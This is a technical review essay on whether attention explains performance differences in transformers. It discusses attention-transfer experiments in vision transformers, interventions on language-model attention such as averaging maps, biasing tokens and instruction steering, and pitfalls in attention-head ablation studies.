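In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li and colleagues transferred attention from a trained model, the teacher, to untrained models, the students. The teacher was ViT-L, a 24-layer model pretrained with masked autoencoding (MAE), a form of masked image modelling. After fine-tuning on the ImageNet-1K dataset, it classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 83.0% for the same architecture trained from scratch. The students started with random parameters and received only the teacher's attention maps, in one of two ways.

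In Attention Copy, every image goes through both networks. The frozen teacher computes attention maps, and each student head uses the corresponding map instead of computing its own. The student applies these maps to its own value vectors, and training adjusts its value matrices, feed-forward blocks and other parameters. The student still needs the teacher after training because each new image requires new maps.

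In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own maps and learns to match the teacher's. Training minimises

classification loss + λ × mismatch between the attention maps

where the mismatch is a cross-entropy added up over heads and layers. The student can depart from the teacher's maps where that helps classification, and it works without the teacher after training. The best result used λ = 3 and matched only the first 18 layers.

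| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Copying maps from the pretrained teacher | 85.1% |
| Copying maps from the fine-tuned teacher | 85.6% |
| Distilling maps from the pretrained teacher | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7% |

The pretrained teacher had learned only to reconstruct images, but its attention maps helped the student classify them. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because Li and colleagues chose which attention maps the student received.

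### How much of the advantage does attention explain?

Copying recovered this share of the difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning:

(85.1 − 83.0) / (85.7 − 83.0) = 2.1 / 2.7 = 77.8%

This calculation resembles mediation analysis, a statistical method that asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Here the cause is pretraining, the mediator is attention and the outcome is accuracy. A full analysis would need all four combinations in this table:

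| | Other parameters from scratch | Other parameters pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from scratch | 83.0% | Not measured |
| Pretrained attention | 85.1% | 85.7% |

The 77.8% comes from the left column, where pretrained attention is added to a new model. We could instead remove pretrained attention from the fine-tuned model and measure its accuracy, which is the missing figure. If accuracy fell to 83.0%, attention would account for the whole gap by that measure. If it stayed at 85.7%, attention would account for none of the gap, because the other pretrained parameters would be enough on their own.

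Li and colleagues also copied only the teacher's value vectors and let the student compute its own attention. That student reached 84.4%, which recovers 52% of the gap. Copying the attention maps recovered 77.8%. The two shares add up to about 130%, so attention maps and value vectors must provide some of the same benefit. The remaining 22.2% therefore doesn't measure how much everything except attention contributed.

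The share also includes what the student learned because it had the teacher's maps during training. Li and colleagues argue that a model must combine tokens properly to learn good features, meaning useful internal representations of the image. Part of the 2.1 points may come from such features, so a finished model might not gain as much from new attention maps.

The teacher computes the maps from its own features, so the student also benefits from those features, even though it starts without any pretrained ones. In the examples Li and colleagues show, the maps already separate the main object from its background.

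### Did the student just relearn the teacher?

Several controls suggest that the student didn't simply copy the teacher. The student's internal representations were no more similar to the fine-tuned model's than those of a model trained independently from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 86.3%, which means they often made different mistakes. A student trained to match the teacher's features instead of its attention reached only 81.3%.

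The content of the maps also mattered. With a randomly initialised teacher, copying gave 72.7% and distillation 76.3%, both far below training from scratch.

Li and colleagues also copied only some of the attention maps. Copying more layers always helped, and later layers helped more than earlier ones. Copying just the last 15 layers gave nearly the full benefit, as did copying 12 of the 16 heads in each layer. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on a single layer or head.

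A closer match to the teacher's attention didn't always mean higher accuracy. Copying only the queries gave 85.6%, better than copying the complete maps, while copying only the keys gave 84.4%. Yet the student with copied queries had attention maps that were less similar to the teacher's. Li and colleagues warn that such comparisons are imperfect, because two layers can divide the same attention differently among their heads and produce the same output.

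### Averaging the maps before copying them

In an appendix, Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's attention maps before giving them to the student. This directly tests whether averaging preserves what made the teacher's attention useful.

| Average over | What the student receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate map for every image, layer and head | 85.1% |
| Layers | The same set of maps in every layer | 82.7% |
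| Heads | The same map for every head in a layer | 82.2% |
| Query tokens | The same attention weights for every patch of an image | 79.9% |
| Images | The same maps for every image | 79.7% |

With attention averaged over layers, the student did no better than a model trained from scratch, which scored 83.0%. The student still had a different map for each image and head, with separate weights for every pair of patches. Most comparisons between models discard much more detail. For example, Luo and colleagues' visual attention score reduces each model's attention to one number.

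Li and colleagues similarly argue that averaging attention over images hides how it varies from image to image, and they consider this variation responsible for the full benefit of pretraining. They point to the averages in *Teaching Matters* (2022), which found that attention distance rises in the later layers of supervised and contrastive models but stays lower in models trained to reconstruct images.

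Another table in the same appendix lists the baseline for training from scratch as 79.7% instead of the 83.0% in the main results, with no explanation for the difference. Maps averaged over layers would give a 3.0-point advantage over the lower baseline. With either baseline, they give 2.4 points less than the original maps.

An average map can also be a bad replacement for reasons unrelated to comparing models. If one layer of the teacher attends to neighbouring patches and a later layer attends to the whole object, their average may suit neither layer. A student forced to use that average will do badly, even if better models reliably have different averages from worse ones. The experiment therefore makes it hard to argue that the average contains what made the better model better, but it doesn't rule out using average attention to *predict* which model is better.

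Even the worst of the averaged maps beat the random teacher's maps by 7 points, so they were of some use. A further test would be to average the maps of a model trained from scratch and have students copy those too. If students did equally well with both sets, the averages would contain none of the pretrained model's advantage.

### Other teachers and other data

The share of the advantage that attention recovers varies greatly between teachers. MoCo v3 and DINO are self-supervised methods that don't reconstruct pixels, and FLIP learns from images paired with text. ViT-B is a smaller version of ViT-L, and ViT-H is a larger one. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

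| Teacher | Scratch | Fine-tuned | Copied | Distilled | Share, copied | Share, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 82.5 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.4 | −45% | 82% |
| MAE, ViT-L | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 78% | 100% |
| MAE, ViT-H | 83.0 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 79% | 85% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-L | 83.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | −50% | 30% |
| FLIP, ViT-L | 83.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 82% | 70% |
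| DINO, ViT-B | 82.5 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 82.8 | −29% | 43% |

Li and colleagues write that copying attention achieves most of the benefit for every pretraining method, but with MoCo v3 and DINO it did worse than training from scratch. These two teachers beat training from scratch by at most a point, so small changes in accuracy would greatly change the share of the gain that copying recovers. Even so, the 77.8% share for one MAE model is not a general estimate of how much attention matters.

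Transfer also worked less well on images unlike those used in pretraining. On three versions of iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, copying attention recovered between 48% and 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. The distilled student and the fine-tuned model had equal accuracy on ImageNet, but the student did worse on all four test sets with different kinds of images. On ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions, the student scored 56.8% and the fine-tuned model 59.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained features help with unfamiliar images even when they aren't needed for familiar ones.

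Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*. Attention transfer helped the student with seven families and hurt it with four, including the widely used DINOv2 and CLIP. In the worst case, the student scored 5.1 points below one trained from scratch.

Qin and colleagues traced these failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2, for example, has LayerScale, a component that rescales the output of each block, and the standard student doesn't. When they added the missing components to the student with random starting values, transfer became helpful for all four families. The components didn't help by themselves. When the student trained from scratch, adding DINOv2's components lowered its accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%.

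The same attention may therefore help one model and harm another, although it isn't certain that the failing students had the same attention as the teacher. Under distillation, their attention matched the teacher's closely in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. For copying, the paper says that the student receives the teacher's frozen projection weights, and later that the student's attention maps are the teacher's by construction. These descriptions conflict, because copied weights would produce different maps in a student whose other parameters differ. Some students may have failed because the teacher's attention wasn't successfully transferred.

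Attention maps that looked better did not transfer better either. Qin and colleagues measured how well each map located the main object in an image. DeiT-B, whose attention transferred successfully, scored 51.6%, while DINOv2-B, whose attention failed to transfer, scored 69.8%. Adding the missing components to the student made transfer work from BEiTv2, another of the failing families, but lowered this score from 68.2% to 51.6%.

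They also compared attention with feed-forward blocks by starting a student with the teacher's weights for one of the two and then fine-tuning all of the student's weights. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with random starting weights.

| Teacher | Attention weights only | Feed-forward weights only |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | +5.7 | +11.7 |
| DINOv2-S | −1.6 | +3.9 |
| CLIP-B | −0.9 | +4.4 |

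Feed-forward weights helped more with all three teachers. This experiment transferred parameters, not attention maps, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results. But it is another reason not to use the share recovered through attention to judge how much everything else matters.

### The same attention with different accuracy

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tracked students' attention and performance during training. The models were small and learned to recognise 100 classes of image. Distillation copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly. Measured by KL divergence, the students' attention ended up 97 times closer to the teacher's than the attention of models fine-tuned from the teacher's own weights.

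Ponnock first stopped each run when accuracy on validation images seemed to have levelled off, then repeated the run for the full 300 passes through the data. The robustness gap is the share of its accuracy that a fine-tuned model kept on unfamiliar images, minus the share that the student kept.

| Run | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, full training | Robustness gap, stopped early | Robustness gap, full training |
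|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 86.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 3 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

In the first run, accuracy rose by 6 points after the early stop, although the main measure of attention structure had reached its final value by the 24th pass. The student's attention kept moving slightly closer to the teacher's, but most of the later improvement presumably came from the student's features. Models with nearly identical attention can therefore differ substantially in performance. Similar performance doesn't require similar attention either, since the fine-tuned models reached about 89% with attention very different from that of the fully trained students.

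How much of the advantage distillation recovers also depends on when training stops. Averaged over the three runs, it recovered 16% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning when training stopped early and 79% after full training. Li and colleagues trained for fixed periods, so their weaker results on unfamiliar images might partly reflect training length. But Ponnock's models had one-fourteenth as many parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models. On images with noise and other corruptions, the fully trained students also remained about 4.5 points behind the one fine-tuned model tested.

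Ponnock then added a penalty that made different patches attend to more varied parts of the image. The strongest penalty changed this variety by half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models, with no detectable effect on robustness. Each penalty strength had only three runs, so an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also moved attention in only one direction, away from the patterns in the fine-tuned models.

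### Attention patterns in language models

An earlier experiment with language models gave new models simple attention patterns instead of a teacher's maps. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) studied why pretrained BERT learns a reasoning puzzle better than a copy that starts untrained. Each puzzle lists statements in random order, such as "a = +1; c = +b; b = −a", and the model has to work out the value of each variable. They used chains of 12 variables, trained both models to predict the first six, and tested them on all 12. Pretrained BERT did much better than the other model on the later variables.

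They noticed two useful patterns in BERT's heads. In one, a token attends to other occurrences of the same token, which connects the two mentions of "a". In the other, it attends to nearby tokens, which connects the two sides of a statement. They trained two heads in each layer of a randomly initialised model to produce these patterns on random sequences of tokens. Then they trained the whole model, including those heads, on the puzzle.

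This preparation gave the model much of BERT's advantage without any pretraining on real text. On a harder version of the puzzle, it matched pretraining or did slightly better. The two patterns are simple enough to write down, so researchers can describe what the useful attention does as well as show that it helps. But solving the puzzle requires exactly the two operations that the patterns perform, so it is a favourable test.

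Simple patterns did less well on ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of BERT that replaced all the learned attention with fixed rules and local filters. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it had an F1 score of 82.5, against 88.2 for ordinary BERT. A version that also kept three learned heads per layer scored 88.1.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained larger language models to predict patterns on grids whose cells change according to hidden rules, then trained them on text. The grid training improved perplexity on text, mathematics and code by about 4–6% in models with up to 3 billion parameters. To find out which parameters carried the benefit, they reset some of them to random values before the training on text. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance most. Keeping the feed-forward weights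 made no noticeable difference for code and worsened results on web text.

In this experiment, "attention weights" means the parameters of the attention layers, not the numbers in an attention map. Those parameters include the value matrices, so the benefit may not come from the attention maps alone. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads that match repeated sequences as in randomly initialised models, which is consistent with the maps contributing. To separate the maps' effect from that of the value and output matrices, one could reset only the query and key matrices in one model and only the value and output matrices in another.

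## Does changing attention directly change performance?

When a student network trains with a teacher's attention maps, its other parameters can adapt to them. Changing the attention of an already trained model is therefore a more direct test of how much its performance depends on attention. Researchers have tried this in text models by replacing attention maps, shifting attention towards chosen tokens, and training only the parameters that compute the attention weights.

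### Replacing attention maps with their average

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested how much pretrained models need to adapt their attention to each input. They averaged each head's attention maps over a dataset, position by position, and made the head use that average for every text. They did this with base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They kept the models frozen and trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors for each of six tasks.

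Replacing all the attention maps with fixed ones lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original models. Replacing only the half that seemed least dependent on the input made little or no difference, and sometimes raised the score. Fixed maps can reproduce two patterns found in these models. In about 90% of the averaged maps, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of heads put most of their weight on BERT-style special markers.

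The results behind the 8% average differ greatly between tasks. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base, with 1 being the best possible. With attention set to zero, the model passes no information between words. The last column compares the other two versions with this zero-attention baseline, using the published scores.

| Task | Original | Average maps | Attention set to zero | Share of attention's benefit kept |
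|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Recognising names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

On review sentiment, the classifier reaches 0.80 without any attention in the model, so the score can't fall far. Fixed maps kept the smallest share of the benefit on MRPC and MNLI, the two tasks that compare two texts. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' finding that such tasks depend more on attention.

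The models with higher original scores lost a larger share of their performance when their attention maps were fixed. This partly supports the idea that attention explains performance gaps. For example, if one model scores 80 and another 75, and fixed maps lower their scores by 10% and 6% respectively, the scores fall to 72 and 70.5 and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.5. Most of the better model's advantage would then depend on adapting its attention to the input.

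But the result comes from only six models in three families, and a better model may simply be easier to damage because its layers fit each other more closely. The result also doesn't support *average* attention as the explanation. The fixed maps keep each head's average weight between any two positions and remove only the variation around it, so this average can't measure what the models lost.

Another limitation is that the models were frozen, and Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned models may use attention differently. Their classifier also trained on the altered vectors from every layer, so it could compensate for some of the changes. Performance fell more when the models predicted missing words, which was their pretraining task. Fixed maps raised log perplexity by 1 to 1.5, from about 2. The increase was only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which had a different pretraining task, so Hassid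 and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the other models' specialisation in predicting missing words.

### Some layers matter much more than others

In *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the attention weights in two adjacent layers of the 32-layer LLaMA3-8B at a time. They used either the preceding layer's weights or equal weights for all tokens. Even using the preceding layer's weights could make performance collapse in the early layers, while equal weights had little effect in the deep layers. The researchers suggest that token vectors grow as each layer adds to them, which makes it harder for a late layer to change them much.

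The number of layers that need accurate attention depends on the task. To keep 90% of its performance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the model needed accurate weights only in the early layers. It needed them in the first half of the layers for MMLU and in most layers for GSM8K. The next table shows what happened when several layers at once reused the preceding layer's attention. The last column is an average over 12 benchmarks.

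| Layers that reuse attention | PIQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 65.0% | 51.7% | 100% |
| The 10 most robust | 78.5% | 60.4% | 26.2% | 90% |
| 17 | 68.6% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 51% |

Even in the ten most robust layers, borrowed attention halved the score on school mathematics.

These losses occurred even though adjacent layers have almost the same attention when the heads are averaged, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.05. Averaging hid differences that the model needed. Heads have no fixed order, and when Mu and colleagues compared heads with the same number in each layer, the divergence rose to about 0.2. They then added small trained modules, with 0.7% as many parameters as the model, that matched up similar heads and corrected the remaining differences. With these modules, 17 layers could share attention and the model kept 97% of its performance.

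An average over layers has a similar problem. If Mₗ is the attention to some group of tokens in layer l, and sₗ is how strongly performance depends on it, a small change in attention changes performance by roughly

s₁ΔM₁ + s₂ΔM₂ + … + s_LΔM_L

A plain average treats performance as equally sensitive to attention in every layer. Suppose one 32-layer model gains 0.10 of attention to useful tokens in each of four early layers, and another gains 0.10 in each of 16 late layers. The average rises by 0.0125 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. If performance is ten times as sensitive to attention in the early layers, the first model improves two and a half times as much as the second, despite its smaller rise in average attention.

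We can't reuse the sensitivities from Mu and colleagues' experiment, because they vary with the task. Also, even if flattening a layer's attention lowers performance, increasing that layer's attention to a particular kind of token won't necessarily improve it.

### Attention and distance

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied an average over all layers and heads. They measured the weight that a token gives to the token d places before it, using Wikipedia text, and how far this weight falls as d increases from 5:

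fall at distance d = 1 − (average weight at d) / (average weight at 5)

The attention weight dropped steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. The paper acknowledges that some of this drop is arithmetic, because attention has a fixed total. It also had to exclude distance 100, because the token 100 places back was sometimes the first token, which is an attention sink. LLaMA-3.2-1B's average weight at that distance was 3.7 times its average at distance 5.

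To see whether the fall predicts how well a model retrieves information, they gave models four facts about invented names, separated by filler text, and asked about one of them. A model succeeded if it ranked the correct name above the other three, which would happen by chance about 25% of the time. They ran 200 trials at each distance.

| Model | Distance | Average weight | Fall from distance 5 | Correct name ranked first |
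|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | 0.0089 | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 | 80 | 0.0015 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 0.0061 | 44.9% | 35.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 80 | 0.0011 | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 10 | 0.0070 | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 80 | 0.0021 | 81.7% | 84.0% |

In Dangal and Shakya's results, OPT's attention falls less than LLaMA's and OPT retrieves more, which is what we would expect if the fall mattered for retrieval. At both distances in the table, the models with the smaller fall did better. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless conclude that the fall doesn't predict retrieval, and give the comparison between LLaMA and OPT as their best evidence.

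The average weight is a worse predictor. At distance 10, GPT-2 has the highest average weight and the lowest retrieval score. Within LLaMA and OPT, retrieval improves with distance while attention falls, although moving the target fact also changed the spacing between the facts.

Three models are too few to settle the question, especially since GPT-2 has about a tenth as many parameters as the others and scored below chance. The attention figures also come from ordinary Wikipedia text, not from the retrieval test, so they don't show how much attention any model gave to the correct name.

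### A bias towards function words

Dangal and Shakya then changed attention directly. They chose articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, because other experiments suggested that these tokens help models keep track of context. In one of those experiments, adding commas at clause boundaries 80 tokens before a word lowered the probability GPT-2 gave that word by 0.007, while adding random words lowered it by 0.029.

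The intervention adds a constant B to the score of every function token before the softmax, in every layer and head. If these tokens had a share p of a head's attention, their new share is

eᴮp / (eᴮp + 1 − p)

When B was at its highest setting, 2, the average weight on function tokens five places back rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The next table shows the effects on what the paper calls degradation, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean improvement.

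| Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement; largest gain 0.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at distance 15, −1.53 at distance 40, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse at every strength, by up to 5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but doesn't determine its performance. They think function tokens help through the information in their vectors. Adding a comma gives the model a new vector, whereas the bias only makes it attend more to vectors it already has.

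This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With two runs, an effect must be almost 13 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so the LLaMA-3.2-1B result can't rule out a useful gain. Dangal and Shakya call the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. They checked the shift in attention only at distance 5, and say an attention sink might have absorbed it at longer distances.

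The size of the shift is also puzzling. If function tokens had 30% of a head's attention, a bias of 2 should raise their share to 76%. An increase of only 16–24% would mean they already had about 80%. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 equals its average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included other tokens. The paper also uses "degradation" for both falling attention and worse predictions, without defining which one this experiment measured. If it measured falling attention, the results are not evidence about performance.

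### Training only the queries and keys

Other experiments have improved performance by directing attention to tokens that matter for the task. *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* (Cho, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts with four labelled examples, such as reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a text for the model to label. When the model is about to answer, some heads attend mainly to the earlier labels, and the model tends to repeat the label that receives the most attention.

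In those heads, training minimised

A × Σ αᵢ over wrong labels + B × Σ (1 − αᵢ) over correct labels

where αᵢ is the weight that the last token gives to label i, and A and B set the strength of the penalty and the reward. Training updated only the query and key matrices and used 512 prompts for each dataset. Average accuracy over eight classification datasets rose in all nine models, by between 2.3 and 17.6 points.

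This is unusually clean evidence that a change in attention can produce a gain. The value matrices and feed-forward blocks kept their original parameters, so the improvement had to come through the attention weights. The attention penalties that researchers used for code and vision-language models didn't isolate attention this way.

However, more attention to the correct label wasn't enough. These are the average accuracies for three models when Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method. The full method adjusts A during training, and the other versions keep it fixed.

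| Training | Llama3 8B | Falcon3 7B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.60 | 67.55 | 72.61 |
| Full method | 80.20 | 79.59 | 78.21 |
| Fixed reward and penalty | 80.07 | 76.86 | 73.35 |
| Fixed reward and penalty, all heads | 70.39 | 75.57 | 73.51 |
| Reward only | 63.54 | 72.13 | 72.71 |
| Penalty only | 58.79 | 56.47 | 73.36 |

Rewarding attention to the correct label without penalising attention to the wrong ones made Llama3 8B perform worse than it did before training. Applying the training to all heads lowered that model's score by almost 10 points, but it lowered Falcon3's by only 1.3 and did not lower the DeepSeek model's. Cho and colleagues suggest that some heads have other functions that the model still depends on.

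The gains were also specific to the training data. Qwen2.5 32B had an average accuracy of 75.3% before training. After training, its accuracy was 79.6% on the dataset used for training but 65.0% on other datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the final answers gave 82.1% on the training dataset and 62.2% on the others. An attention pattern that improves one task can therefore make a model worse at another.

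### Boosting attention to instructions

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of bias as Dangal and Shakya, a constant added in every layer and head, but applied it to the user's instruction. They called the method InstABoost and tuned the size of the bias on separate validation examples.

They compared it with two earlier methods. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which changes only selected heads and multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the instruction by 0.01 before rescaling. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which changes all heads, but only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct's success rates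 at adopting a persona, expressing an emotion and answering questions.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without steering | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 56.0% |

InstABoost made the model follow instructions about style much more often but didn't improve its answers to questions. This makes sense if the model already understood the questions but lacked the knowledge to answer them, since paying more attention to the instruction wouldn't supply that knowledge.

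Too much attention to the instruction can leave too little for the rest of the prompt. In one example, Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to sound sad and asked it to define art. It gave a sad answer about art when SpotLight's attention target was 20%, but wrote only about being sad when the target was 40%.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Changing every head in the same way can't be the whole reason why Dangal and Shakya's bias failed, because InstABoost does that too and works. The choice of tokens is a more likely reason. An instruction specifies what the output should be like, so a model that ignores it can improve by attending to it more, whereas models rarely give too little attention to commas or prepositions.

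Whether selecting heads helps seems to depend partly on how strong the change in attention is. PASTA's factor of 0.01 is equivalent to a bias of 4.6, which would raise an instruction's share of attention from 10% to 92%. A change that large may explain why Zhang and colleagues got worse results from steering all heads than from steering a selection. SpotLight changes attention more gently, and Venkateswaran and Contractor found that it beat PASTA on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. In seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight added 5 to 11 percentage points to the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction, while PASTA changed that share by between −3 and +3 points.

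Selecting heads can still reduce side effects. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made models follow a system prompt over contradictory user instructions by multiplying the value vectors of the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 79–86% when they did this only in heads that favoured the user's instruction, and 81–86% when they did it in all heads. But repetitive, degenerate output was more common when they changed all heads (0.29%) than when they changed only the selected ones (0.02%).

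Zeng and colleagues also report that scaling the values worked better than steering the attention weights, which reached 58–79%. Scaling a token's value has the same immediate effect on a head's output as scaling its attention weight, except that the other tokens' weights don't shrink. Comparing average attention scores could miss a change in the values.

Which heads to steer also depends on the task. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B averaged 73.5 on four tasks. PASTA raised the average to 95.5 when the researchers selected heads using training data from all four tasks, and to 85.9 when they left out the task being tested. On one task, which asks for a person's occupation in JSON format, PASTA then got only 49.1% of occupations right, compared with 73.6% for ordinary prompting with examples.

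Steering can also shift attention in a way that researchers don't intend, because a bias that increases attention to one part of the input reduces it elsewhere. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of models that process speech from several speakers, found that where this attention comes from depends on the strength of the bias. At a strength of 2, 82% of the extra attention to the chosen speaker came from other segments of speech.

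In all the successful cases, someone told the model which tokens mattered. Cho and colleagues used the correct labels, and the instruction-steering methods need a person or program to mark the instruction. Venkateswaran and Contractor marked the supporting facts when they improved answers on HotpotQA, a test with ten paragraphs per question. These experiments show that a model can do better if it attends more to the right tokens, but not that this explains why one trained model outperforms another. To show that, researchers would have to measure the difference in attention between the two models and change the weaker model's attention by the same amount.

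### How head ablations can mislead

An ablation can give a wrong answer if the code doesn't remove the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that was supposed to remove one attention head at a time from GPT-2 small. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together, so it didn't remove any single head.

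Suppose a block has two heads that output the numbers a and b, and its output matrix turns them into (a + b, a − b). Removing the first head means setting a to 0, which gives (b, −b). Setting the first number of the block's output to 0 instead gives (0, a − b), which still depends on both heads.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. The faulty method's estimates of each head's effect correlated at only 0.057 with the correct method's, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

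Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 got 0% on simple addition, so removing a head couldn't lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

Any ranking of 144 heads has a top five, even if the differences between them are noise, so Huang selected the five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.412, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for heads chosen at random and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind lowered the log-probability as much as the selected heads did.

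That still didn't show that the five heads were specialised for copying, since removing them might damage everything the model does. Removing them did affect copying more than addition, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, that share rose to 27.4%.

Huang also warns that no head output was exactly zero in training, so zeroing heads has the same weakness as deleting words from a text. Hassid and colleagues' results suggest how much the choice of replacement can matter. On a name-recognition task, setting RoBERTa's attention to zero lowered the score by 0.35, while replacing each attention map with its average lowered it by 0.03.
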